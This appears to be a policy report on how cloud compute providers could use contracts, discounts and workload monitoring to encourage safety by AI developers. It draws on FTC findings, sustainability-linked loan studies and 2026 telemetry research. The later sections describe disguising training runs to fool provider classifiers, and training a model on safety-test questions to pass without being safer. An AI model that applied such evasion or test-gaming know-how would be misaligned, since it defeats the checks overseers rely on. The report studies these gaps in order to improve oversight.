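Anthropic decides what the pharmacy and its shoppers may use Claude for. Its *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow its usage policy and to use the service only where Anthropic allows it. AWS includes these terms in its own, so the pharmacy accepts them by using the service. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, the pharmacy is also responsible for what its shoppers do. If it learns that a shopper is using the chatbot for something forbidden, it must cut off that shopper's access immediately.

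Anthropic receives the shoppers' messages and processes them outside AWS, so it can check whether they follow its policy. Anthropic and AWS may also exchange information about the pharmacy's account and usage.

If the pharmacy bought Claude through Bedrock instead, AWS would do more of the checking. Outside developers can set their own conditions there too, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the licences and terms for each model. AWS may use automated tools to look for harmful content, including possible violations of the developer's rules. Its general right to tell the developer about a customer's usage does not cover message content. Anthropic would therefore depend more on AWS to notice misuse.

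The AWS agreement makes the pharmacy responsible for what its users do but lets it decide how to control them, so it lacks a full pass-down clause. Google's customers similarly promise not to let their end users or other third parties do anything on the forbidden list. AWS bans customers from reselling its services, and OpenAI may not resell CoreWeave's capacity without permission. AWS customers and OpenAI may still use the capacity to serve their own customers.

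These arrangements work reasonably well for bans, since the same uses are forbidden for everyone. A duty to run safety tests would be harder to pass down, because each company in the chain would need to know which tests its customer should run and would want evidence that the customer had run them.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have closer ties with the developers they have invested in. The most detailed account of these ties is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer-protection agency. The staff examined internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, up to September 2024. They left many details out of the published findings to protect trade secrets.

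The developers agreed to spend much of the money they received from each investor on that investor's own cloud. According to public reports, Anthropic had at the time committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company reasoned internally that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if the partner ran out of money. This supports the view that the risk of unpaid bills gives a provider only a weak reason to care about a developer's safety.

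In several partnerships, the cloud company also received a share of the developer's revenue. Some contracts restricted how the developer could sell its models. At least one barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Such a term could make a cautious release harder, because a developer that wanted to test a risky model on a small group of its own customers might have to offer it to the cloud company's customers as well.

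The cloud companies could learn far more about their partners than CoreWeave's contract lets it learn about OpenAI. Depending on the partnership, they had access to revenue and customer numbers, technical details of new models, and the methods for developing and testing them. At least one partnership allowed engineers to work inside the other company for long periods. This access could help a provider judge how careful a developer is.

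But the FTC staff found that the cloud companies valued the information for commercial reasons. They used it to plan data centres and hoped to use it to improve their own models. One planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. A developer that expects its investor to become a competitor has good reason to limit what the investor sees, even if the investor asks about safety.

At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. After it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings, in part to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". The key terms that FTC staff list include no safety standard that a developer must meet to keep its compute or discount.

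### How the Microsoft–OpenAI terms have changed

OpenAI originally had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company, though they will still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or does not want to support them. Microsoft remains its main cloud partner, but OpenAI could now more easily move some of its business from Microsoft to other providers if the two disagreed about a condition of use.

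Microsoft also no longer gives OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products, which appears to end the share of about 20% that OpenAI used to record as revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030. The percentage will stay the same regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, but the total is now capped.

The limit could affect how much OpenAI gains from safety work. In the earlier example, a testing programme cost the developer $350 and made customers willing to pay $10 more per unit. Suppose the provider charges its own cost of $20 per unit and also takes 20% of the developer's revenue.

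| | Without testing | With testing | Gain before the programme's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 37.5 | 42.5 | – |
| Final price | $62.50 | $67.50 | – |
| Developer's profit | $1,125 | $1,445 | $320 |
| Provider's profit | $469 | $574 | $105 |
| Joint profit | $1,594 | $2,019 | $425 |

Together, the two firms would gain more from testing than it costs, but the developer's own gain is $30 less than the cost. The provider could get the developer to buy the testing programme by contributing between $30 and $105. The developer would also buy it if it had already paid the maximum under the revenue share, because it would then keep everything it earned from additional sales and gain the full $425.

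A capped revenue share therefore works more like a fixed fee if the developer expects to reach the cap anyway. This would strengthen OpenAI's incentive to do safety work that customers will pay for, but Microsoft would gain less from that work, at least through the revenue share.

### Whether any price depends on safety conduct

None of these published terms makes compute cheaper for a developer that behaves more safely. AWS and CoreWeave permit some uses, forbid others, and in most cases can penalise violations. The payment and termination clauses in CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta contain no discount for testing models or vetting customers. Cloud companies advertise large discounts, such as about 56% on some of Google's AI chips, but customers get them by committing to use the capacity for several years. Google's conditional financing for Anthropic depends partly on revenue.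 CoreWeave charges OpenAI more when OpenAI asks for stricter security.

AWS comes closest to rewarding a precaution in a promise about intellectual property. If someone claims that the output of certain AWS AI services infringes their rights, AWS will defend the customer in court and pay any damages, without limit. The customer loses this protection if the claim arises after it has been told to stop using the output, if it ignores AWS's instructions, or if it fails to switch on the available filters. Free legal protection is worth money, so AWS is in effect paying its customers to use the filters. The promise shows that a supplier can attach a financial benefit to a specific precaution, although it does not cover other developers' models on Bedrock or other kinds of harm.

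Other contracts may go further without outsiders knowing. CoreWeave sets its prices in separate order forms, which are confidential under its agreements with OpenAI and Meta. The full partnership contracts that the FTC staff studied are not public either, nor are the discounts that cloud companies negotiate privately. A safety discount for OpenAI could be in one of its order forms, which override the main agreement where the two conflict. The order form would probably have to give CoreWeave new rights to information, because under the main agreement CoreWeave could not check whether OpenAI had earned the discount.

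## Discounts and charges tied to safety conduct

None of the published compute contracts pays developers for being careful. A provider that wanted to would have to decide how large the reward should be and what a developer must do to earn it. The reward has to cover the cost of the precaution, and has to be larger if the provider often mistakes careless developers for careful ones. Since 2017, banks have offered a comparable reward through loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's environmental or social record. Several studies have found that these loans did little to change borrowers' behavior.

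### Pricing in the expected harm

Ideally, the price of each unit of capacity would equal the cost of supplying it plus the cost of the harm it is likely to cause. The developer would then have to treat harm to strangers like any other cost. When a government charges for that harm, economists call the charge a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou.

The charge encourages care only if it varies with the developer's conduct. In the earlier example, capacity costs $20 per unit, each unit of service causes $60 of harm to third parties, and a $350 safety programme halves that harm without customers noticing. A flat surcharge of $60 would raise the wholesale price to $80 for every developer, whether or not it has the programme. The provider could instead charge $80 to a developer without the programme and $50 to one with it.

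| Wholesale price | Does the developer buy the programme? | Units sold | Developer's profit | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | No | 40 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $80 for everyone | No | 10 | $100 | $600 | $150 |
| $50 with the programme, $80 without | Yes | 25 | $275 | $750 | $587.50 |

The flat surcharge reduces harm only by reducing sales. A developer that bought the programme would still pay $80 per unit and would lose $250, so it doesn't buy it. When careful developers pay only $50 per unit, the programme is worth buying. Total harm is somewhat higher than under the flat surcharge because the developer sells more, but customers value the extra service at more than its cost and the harm it does combined.

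Even the varying charge restricts sales too much here, because it covers the full harm and the developer adds its own markup. With the programme in place, welfare would peak at $900, with 50 units sold.

The expected harm is also hard to estimate. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, the developer should pay $10 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 1,000, it should pay $100 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities accurately for AI. A provider could more easily choose a specific precaution and pay developers enough to take it.

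### How large the discount has to be

Suppose the precaution costs the developer C, net of any benefit to the developer. The provider gives a discount D to developers that pass a check. A developer that skips the precaution fails the check with probability p, while one that takes it fails by mistake with probability f.

A careful developer expects to gain (1 − f)D − C, and a careless one expects to gain (1 − p)D. Being careful is at least as profitable if

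(1 − f)D − C ≥ (1 − p)D,

which rearranges to

D ≥ C/(p − f).

If C is $2 million, p is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the discount has to exceed $5 million, because at exactly $5 million the developer expects to gain $2.5 million whether or not it complies. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality of the check.

| Chance that a careless developer fails (p) | Chance that a careful developer fails (f) | Smallest discount |
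|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $2.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | $4 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $5 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $20 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No discount works |

As p approaches f, the required discount grows without limit. Catching more careless developers and clearing more careful ones help equally, because only the difference between p and f matters. How high p can be depends on what the provider can detect.

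A $5 million surcharge for failing the check would create the same incentive as a $5 million discount for passing it, but leave the developer worse off. With the discount, a careful developer receives $4.5 million on average for a precaution that costs $2 million. When the firms negotiate a new contract, the provider can recover some of this money through a higher fixed fee.

In the earlier security example, better protection cost the developer $350 and saved the provider $500. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the discount has to be $875, and a careful developer would receive $787.50 of it on average. The provider would lose money unless it also raised the fixed fee by at least $287.50, and the developer would accept an increase of up to $437.50. If the contract didn't let the provider raise the fee, the provider would have no reason to offer the discount.

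The provider should normally pay the reward as a fixed sum, because a lower price per chip-hour would also encourage the developer to buy more compute. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, that can make a disaster more or less likely.

Rewards for cheap precautions would be small compared with the largest compute bills. A $5 million reward is about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Precautions that reduce revenue cost much more. If turning away risky customers cost a developer $500 million of profit in a quarter, the discount would have to be $1.25 billion at the same error rates, or about 13% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill.

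### What each design has to measure

A provider could offer a rebate on safety work, a discount for passing an audit, a refundable deposit or a choice of price tiers. Each requires different information and gives developers a different way to cheat.

| Design | What the provider has to find out | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Rebate on compute for safety work | What each task on the chips was for | Label other work as safety work |
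| Discount for passing an outside audit | Whether the developer's practices meet a standard | Behave well only while the auditor is there |
| Refundable deposit | Whether a breach or accident happened before the refund was due | Hide the incident until after the refund |
| Choice of price tiers | Whether developers in the strict tier follow its rules | Join the strict tier and break the rules |

A rebate on safety work would be attractive if the provider could identify that work. Jensen and colleagues use a single price for all compute, but we can give safety compute its own price in their model. The next table halves that price in the earlier example with two identical developers. The last column shows the results if both developers claim the rebate on all their compute.

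| θ (how much harder safety becomes as performance improves) | Chance of disaster without a rebate | With an honest rebate | If developers label everything as safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 9.3% | 11.6% |

The honest rebate reduces the risk in all three cases, so the provider would not need to know whether θ is above or below the threshold. If developers relabel performance work as safety research, the rebate becomes a general price cut, which raises the risk when θ is high. Jensen and colleagues note that a version of this problem remains even if the provider knows all of the developers' characteristics, because developers can use the same compute for safety or performance. A strict definition of safety research would help, but the provider would have to see enough of each task to apply it.

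An outside audit can cover conduct that leaves no trace on rented chips, such as how a developer vets its customers. But the discount also has to cover the cost of the audit. If preparing for it costs $3 million, a careful developer spends $5 million in total and receives only $4.5 million on average from a $5 million discount, so it would rather not apply. The discount would have to rise to about $5.6 million for applying to be worthwhile.

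The audit result also depends on who hires the auditor. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose its client if it fails the developer, so p is likely to fall. If the provider chooses the auditor, f may rise, because the provider saves $5 million whenever a developer fails the audit. The two firms could reduce both problems by drawing the auditor at random from an agreed list and paying the same fee whatever the result.

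With a deposit, the provider already holds the money when something goes wrong, which helps if an accident bankrupts the developer and leaves it unable to pay a surcharge. The provider could also keep the deposit after an accident instead of inspecting the developer's work. But when accidents are rare, a developer's accident record is weak evidence of how careful it is. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 3% for a careless developer and 1% for a careful one. Then p − f is only 0.02, and the deposit has to be $100 million to encourage a $2 million precaution. If the developer could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, the deposit would cost it $8 million a year unless the provider paid interest.

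Large deposits are plausible in this market, since CoreWeave's usual prepayments would come to at least $1.5 billion on a $10 billion contract. But the provider would have a reason to find fault with the developer and keep the money, so an independent party would have to hold the deposit and decide on the refund.

Price tiers use what developers know about themselves. Suppose a developer with an experienced safety team can meet strict rules for $1 million, while one without such a team would need $4 million. The provider offers each developer a $5 million discount for following the rules, and the error rates are the same as before. The experienced developer joins the strict tier, follows the rules and gains $3.5 million on average. The other developer also joins, but it breaks the rules and gains $2.5 million on average.

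The provider can separate them by charging $3 million to enter the strict tier. The experienced developer still gains $0.5 million by joining, while the other would lose $0.5 million and so stays in the standard tier. The provider has learned which developer finds it cheaper to be careful, but the other developer is no safer than before, which leaves the larger risk in place if that developer is also the more dangerous of the two.

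### When rewards for tests crowd out other safety work

A provider might pay developers for each safety test they complete. It can count these tests, but it cannot easily measure open-ended investigation, such as looking for dangers that no existing test covers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

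Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on the questions in a safety test, so that the model passes without being any safer.

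If the provider can count tests exactly, the best reward for each one is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the benefit of one more test, and B₂ is the benefit of one more hour of investigation. The two kinds of work compete for the developer's resources, and the fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours of investigation that the developer gives up for each additional test.

Suppose a test prevents $10,000 of harm and an hour of investigation prevents $1,000 of harm. If each additional test displaces six hours of investigation, the best reward per test is $4,000. If it displaces ten hours, the best reward is zero, and if it displaces more, the provider should discourage further tests. The reward should also be smaller if the measure is unreliable and the developer dislikes risk.

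The two kinds of work can also support each other. If test results give engineers ideas about what to investigate, more testing leads to more investigation. In that case, C₁₂ is negative, and the best reward is higher than the direct benefit of the test. So a provider would want to know how a developer's safety team divides its time before deciding what to pay for.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best contract may contain no performance pay. They describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder must divide time between it and finishing on schedule, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Developers may investigate risks unprompted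 because they fear lawsuits or their staff care about safety, but these motives could be weak when the likely victims are strangers.

A compute provider can encourage safety work it cannot measure by restricting the activities that compete with that work. For example, it could require a month between the end of training and the release of a model. Engineers would then gain less by skipping a safety investigation, and the provider would only have to check two dates. The developer could still waste the month, so this works best if its staff already want to investigate but lack the time.

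Another solution, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to assign tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. An outside firm could run standard tests for a fee per test, while a salaried team at the developer, with no bonus to chase, looked for unknown dangers. Separating the work is harder if the same people need to do both, for instance because a strange test result only makes sense to someone who knows how the model was built.

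The provider could also subsidise resources that all safety work needs. Holmstrom and Milgrom borrow an example from the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz, in which a government subsidises fire extinguishers because insured homeowners do too little to prevent and fight fires. For a developer, the equivalent might be free chips for its safety team. This would support investigation as well as testing, but the provider would again have to make sure the team did not lend its chips to colleagues training the next model.

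### Evidence from sustainability-linked loans

A sustainability-linked loan is a business loan whose interest rate depends on how the borrower performs against agreed environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets. A target might concern carbon emissions, workplace accidents or a rating from an outside agency. The borrower can spend the money on anything. The terms of a 2019 loan to Crown Holdings, a packaging manufacturer, depend on a score from the rating agency Sustainalytics (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *ESG Lending*).

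| Crown's score | Change in interest rate (percentage points) | Yearly effect on a $500 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or higher | −0.05 | Saves $250,000 |
| 45 to just under 50 | −0.025 | Saves $125,000 |
| 30 to just under 45 | None | None |
| Above 25 but below 30 | +0.025 | Costs $125,000 |
| 25 or lower | +0.05 | Costs $250,000 |

These changes are small even for business loans. A one-step fall in HP's credit rating would have raised the interest rate on a 2020 loan to the company by 0.125 percentage points, five times as much as one step in Crown's loan. Reorg (2023) put the total adjustment for European loans to heavily indebted companies in 2022 at 0.075 to 0.1 percentage points in either direction.

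In a later version of their paper, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied 1,831 of these loans worldwide, made between 2016 and 2021 and worth $989 billion in total. Borrowers tended to have good ESG scores beforehand, and the scores did not improve afterwards. For about 37% of the loans, the researchers found no public information on measurable targets or how these affected the interest rate. These borrowers' scores became significantly worse.

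Including fees, the loans also cost up to 0.18 percentage points more than comparable ordinary loans, which is more than Crown could save by reaching the highest score. Kim and colleagues conclude that borrowers with public targets used the loans to certify an existing commitment, while those with undisclosed terms wanted a green label. Many of the loans were credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash. Borrowers with undisclosed terms were less likely to use theirs, which limited how much they could save from a lower interest rate.

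Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, looked more closely at the targets in 595 loans to listed companies in the European Union and the United States between 2017 and 2022. In one example they gave, the loan was priced at 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and meeting the target reduced this by 0.05 points. Borrowers' ESG ratings did not change significantly after they took out such loans.

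Auzepy and colleagues found details of the targets for 364 loans. Only 15% had a clear benchmark, so outsiders often could not judge whether the targets were ambitious. In 42% of cases, the targets covered issues unlikely to affect the borrower's financial results. About 17% of the loans offered a bonus for success but no penalty for failure, and only half had independent verification at least once a year. The oilfield-services company Schlumberger signed one of these loans in 2021, before it had official sustainability indicators.

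Some borrowers may choose targets they have already met, as Kim and colleagues warned in the 2024 draft. These borrowers would pass the check whatever they did, so p and f would both be zero and no discount could change their conduct. A compute provider would run the same risk if it let developers propose their own safety tests. It could instead set the standard itself or compare each developer with its competitors, but a developer that could buy from other providers might refuse a demanding test.

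Evidence from green loans and sustainability-linked loans suggests that limits on how borrowers use the money may work better than small changes in price. Green loans fund only environmental projects, such as a renewable power plant, while sustainability-linked loans tie the interest rate to the borrower's sustainability performance. *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026) compared 30 green loans and 196 sustainability-linked loans with 3,633 ordinary ones. Borrowers' emissions fell substantially two and three years after green loans, but showed no significant change after sustainability-linked loans. With only 30 green loans, this result could depend on a few unusual companies, and the paper does not claim that the loans caused the reductions.

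*Sustainable finance put to the data test* (De Novellis, 2026), a summary of the study, suggests that sustainability-linked loans work only when their targets are well designed, measurable and relevant. The evidence for this is mixed. Borrowers with clear targets improved their environmental ratings more than other sustainability-linked borrowers, but their emissions did not fall significantly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this if companies worked on whatever the rating agencies measured. Alternatively, the ratings may have captured real improvements other than lower emissions.

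The loans also tended not to go to the companies with the most room to improve. Nguyen and Uzonwanne (2024) found that lenders were 11 percentage points less likely to link the interest rate to sustainability if the borrower had been involved in a harmful environmental incident in the previous year. The lenders instead charged these borrowers higher interest and demanded more financial safeguards. These terms penalize past conduct but give the borrower no specific target to meet for a lower rate.

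*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) found a similar pattern in 5,600 loans made between 2016 and 2024. Borrowers with sustainability-linked loans defaulted less often, but the difference disappeared after controlling for their earlier credit ratings. It came from banks choosing safer companies rather than from any effect of the loans. Sustainability-linked loans fell from 9.75% of corporate lending in 2021 to 3.76% in 2024.

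Some of the evidence is positive. Auzepy and colleagues cite a study by Dursun-de Neef and others that found European companies had better ESG scores after taking out these loans, and Du and colleagues cite research in which some contract designs led to real progress. The studies use different ratings and samples, so the positive and negative findings may not directly contradict each other.

Most of these price incentives were tiny, so their record doesn't show that price incentives cannot work. Crown's best and worst rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, or $500,000 a year on a $500 million loan. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.1, that would pay for precautions costing up to $200,000, which is unlikely to transform a large manufacturer. But 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending would be nearly $10 million in a single quarter, which would pay for precautions costing nearly $4 million.

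But compute providers may find it harder to copy green loans. A bank can send someone to see whether a borrower has built a power plant. A provider that reserved chips for safety research would have to distinguish that research from other work on the same kind of chips.

### Who pays when strangers benefit

In the first discount example, the precaution costs $2 million, and the provider pays a careful developer $4.5 million on average. The provider could recover $2.5 million through a higher fixed fee, but the two firms would still have to bear the remaining $2 million between them. Neither has a reason to if the precaution saves them nothing, even if it prevents $10 million of harm to strangers.

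The problem is worse when a developer rents from several providers. Anthropic, for example, only needs to test a model once, however many providers it uses. Each provider would benefit from a discount that another one offered, so each has a reason to wait for the others to offer it.

A safety label might cover some of the cost. Borrowers paid extra for sustainability-linked loans because they valued the label. Du and colleagues found that early lenders attracted more deposits, while later ones lost deposits as doubts about the loans grew. A developer might pay for a provider's safety certificate if its own customers wanted one. The certificate would appeal most to developers that were already careful, and it would lose its value if careless ones could get it too. Publishing the standard and the results would make this less likely.

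Surcharges solve the provider's funding problem but give it a financial interest in developers falling short on safety. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Responsible Capital* points out that lenders face the same conflict when a borrower's poor performance raises the interest rate. To avoid profiting from the surcharges, the provider could pay them into a separate fund, for example one for outside safety research.

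A government could pay for the discount on behalf of the people it protects, spending $4.5 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The subsidy would have to depend on safety conduct, since a general subsidy for compute would only lower its price. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and others, who found that taxing unsafe development and subsidizing safe development can both reduce risk, but that taxes, unlike subsidies, can lead to overregulation and suppress too much innovation.

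A public subsidy would also change the provider's incentives. If the government refunded every discount, the provider could please developers by passing all of them. In the example, if p fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the subsidy would cost more and developers would have no reason to be careful. The government could prevent this by hiring the auditors itself, or by making the provider repay the refund for any discount it gave a careless developer.

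Some of the money would go to developers that would take the precaution without it. If eight out of ten would do so, paying all ten would cost an average of $45 million but change the conduct of only two, preventing $20 million of harm. The two additional precautions would cost only $4 million, so most of the $45 million would be a transfer from taxpayers to developers. But excluding developers that were already careful would give others a reason to delay precautions until a subsidy arrived.

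A levy could provide the same incentive without using taxpayers' money. Each developer would pay $4.5 million into a fund and receive $5 million back if it passed the check. On average, careful developers would get back their $4.5 million and careless ones only $2.5 million, so the fund would break even if every developer were careful. Developers would still have to pay for the precaution themselves, so a provider that introduced the levy alone would risk losing customers to providers without one.

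## What a compute provider can see of its customers' use

To reward safe conduct, a provider has to tell careful developers from careless ones. The more reliably it can do so, the smaller the discount it has to offer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the first full analysis of what providers can learn about the work on their chips, drew partly on interviews with six commercial compute providers. It concluded that a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and can estimate how much compute the work takes. Unless it sees the customer's code and data, the provider cannot confirm what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a safety test.

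Heim and colleagues wanted providers to help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce the rules against money laundering. A provider could use the information it collects for this purpose to enforce its own contracts.

### Layers of information

| Information | What it reveals | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Who rents which chips, how many and for how long | Very low, because the provider needs them anyway |
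| Hardware utilisation | How hard the chips and memory are working | Low to moderate, because patterns may hint at a model's design |
| Network traffic | Which machines work together, and how much data they exchange with the outside world | Low to moderate if the provider records only volumes |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm | Low for a whole data centre, higher for a single chip |
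| Code and data | Which model is running, on what data and for what purpose | High, because they contain trade secrets and personal data |

Customers may give a false name or address, but according to Heim and colleagues they can hardly alter the record of which chips they rented and for how long. Many providers also record how busy their chips and networks are, mostly to find faults and improve their service. CoreWeave may collect such statistics even under its restrictive contract with OpenAI.

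Network records help a provider tell training from serving because the two produce different traffic. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips that worked at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data with one another in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. Chips that run a public chatbot exchange messages with users over the internet all day.

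Power draw also differs between training and inference, the running of a finished model. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while demand for inference varies randomly, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Chips in a training run also tend to reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

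These measurements don't include the customer's code, but very detailed ones can still expose secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research in which attackers used physical signals from the hardware to recover a model's structure and weights. A provider could reduce this risk by taking only coarse readings and deleting them after classifying the work.

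### Counting compute

A provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a developer could have done on its chips. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 calculations per second. Together they can perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 calculations in that time. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations. The provider would know from the invoice alone that this developer had not exceeded that threshold on the rented chips.

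If the developer rented 50,000 chips instead, the upper limit would be 3.9 × 10^26 calculations, and the invoice alone would not show whether a training run had crossed the line. The developer might have trained one very large model or several small ones, or spent most of the time serving customers. The provider would also need utilisation data. If the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed and spent 60% of their time on one training run, that run took about 9.3 × 10^25 calculations. This is just below the line, but if the estimate were 10% too low, the true figure would be above it.

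Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they intend to run, then compare the declaration with the measurements. The provider would investigate further only if the two did not match or the measurements were unclear. A condition based on compute would therefore need some tolerance around its limit, or would need to let the provider ask questions in borderline cases.

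### Telling training from inference

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence on classification came from research computers. Classifiers trained on one public dataset had reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers had run most of the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

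Three studies from 2026 give more direct evidence. They use different measurements, so a higher percentage in one does not mean its method is better.

| Study | What it measured | Test conditions | Result on undisguised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine basic readings per chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy |
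| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one chip, ten million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from a single H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Power draw of a whole data centre, 20 times a second | Simulated data only | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as utilisation, memory use, power and temperature. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the customer's work. The classifier was at least 99.8% accurate on each chip model left out of its training data. A provider could therefore probably keep using it after buying new hardware, though the test covered only Nvidia chips, and Google and Amazon also rent out chips they designed themselves.

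Even these error rates could cause many false alarms. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training runs, and the same rates apply to whole jobs. It would flag about 49 training runs and 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. It could lower this share by observing each job for longer or by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want to catch every training run, while a compute provider would rather miss a few than accuse innocent customers.

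Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one chip and recorded its power draw while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They tested their classifier on AI models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power draw briefly changes in a characteristic way when it updates the model's weights. Their method needs physical access to the machines, which a compute provider normally has and an outside inspector may not. However, attaching a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be expensive.

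A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. The chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the data centre's power draw rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm. Its exact speed drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

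In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the computing power. Training would be harder to detect in a building that many customers shared equally. The meter detects the rhythm of training, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day, so a provider should combine results from many windows before acting.

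A provider might offer a developer a discount for using certain chips only for inference. If keeping that commitment cost the developer $2 million, the discount would need to be about $2.1 million at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. Few contracts would need an inference-only condition, however. A careful developer and a careless one both train models, and they may look identical in every measurement described so far.

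The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may grow more alike, and that models can now gain abilities from extra compute used after training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the training consists of inference. A developer could also do serious harm without training anything, by running many copies of an existing model to attack computer networks.

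### What it costs to hide training

A developer could disguise its training as other work. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, classifiers that had learned from some disguises still detected an average of 95.2% of training under new disguises. When the team playing the developer could study the classifier's inner workings, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. At 43%, the $2 million commitment would need a discount of about $5 million. Providers therefore have a reason to keep secret how their classifiers work. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

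Disguising training also wastes compute. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training. Their classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, even when its own training data had no examples of the disguise being tested. It detected 48% to 88% under the fourth, and at least 98% after they added another rule.

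Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises against the data-centre meter. The best one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If that held at larger scale, a developer would spend an extra $93 million to $267 million to hide a $100 million training run. Few safety discounts would be worth that much. But a developer that had not yet used up its take-or-pay minimum could use its spare compute for the disguise without raising its bill.

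All these results assume the readings are genuine. A provider that runs the underlying software can collect them itself. If the developer manages the software, as OpenAI does at CoreWeave, some chip readings might come from programs the developer controls. Measurements of power and network traffic taken outside the machines would be harder for the developer to falsify.

### Proving facts without revealing secrets

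A compute provider can learn little about safety tests from hardware data because a test consists mostly of inference. A developer that asks a model 100,000 questions about pathogens uses the chips in much the same way as one that serves 100,000 customers. The power draw of a training run also does not depend noticeably on whether its data include instructions for making a weapon. To verify what a developer tested or trained on, someone has to look at the code and data or obtain proof of what ran.

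Confidential computing might supply that proof. It uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the owner of the machine cannot read. For a safety test, it could work like this:

1. The provider and the developer agree on a test program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer loads the program and the encrypted model into the protected area.
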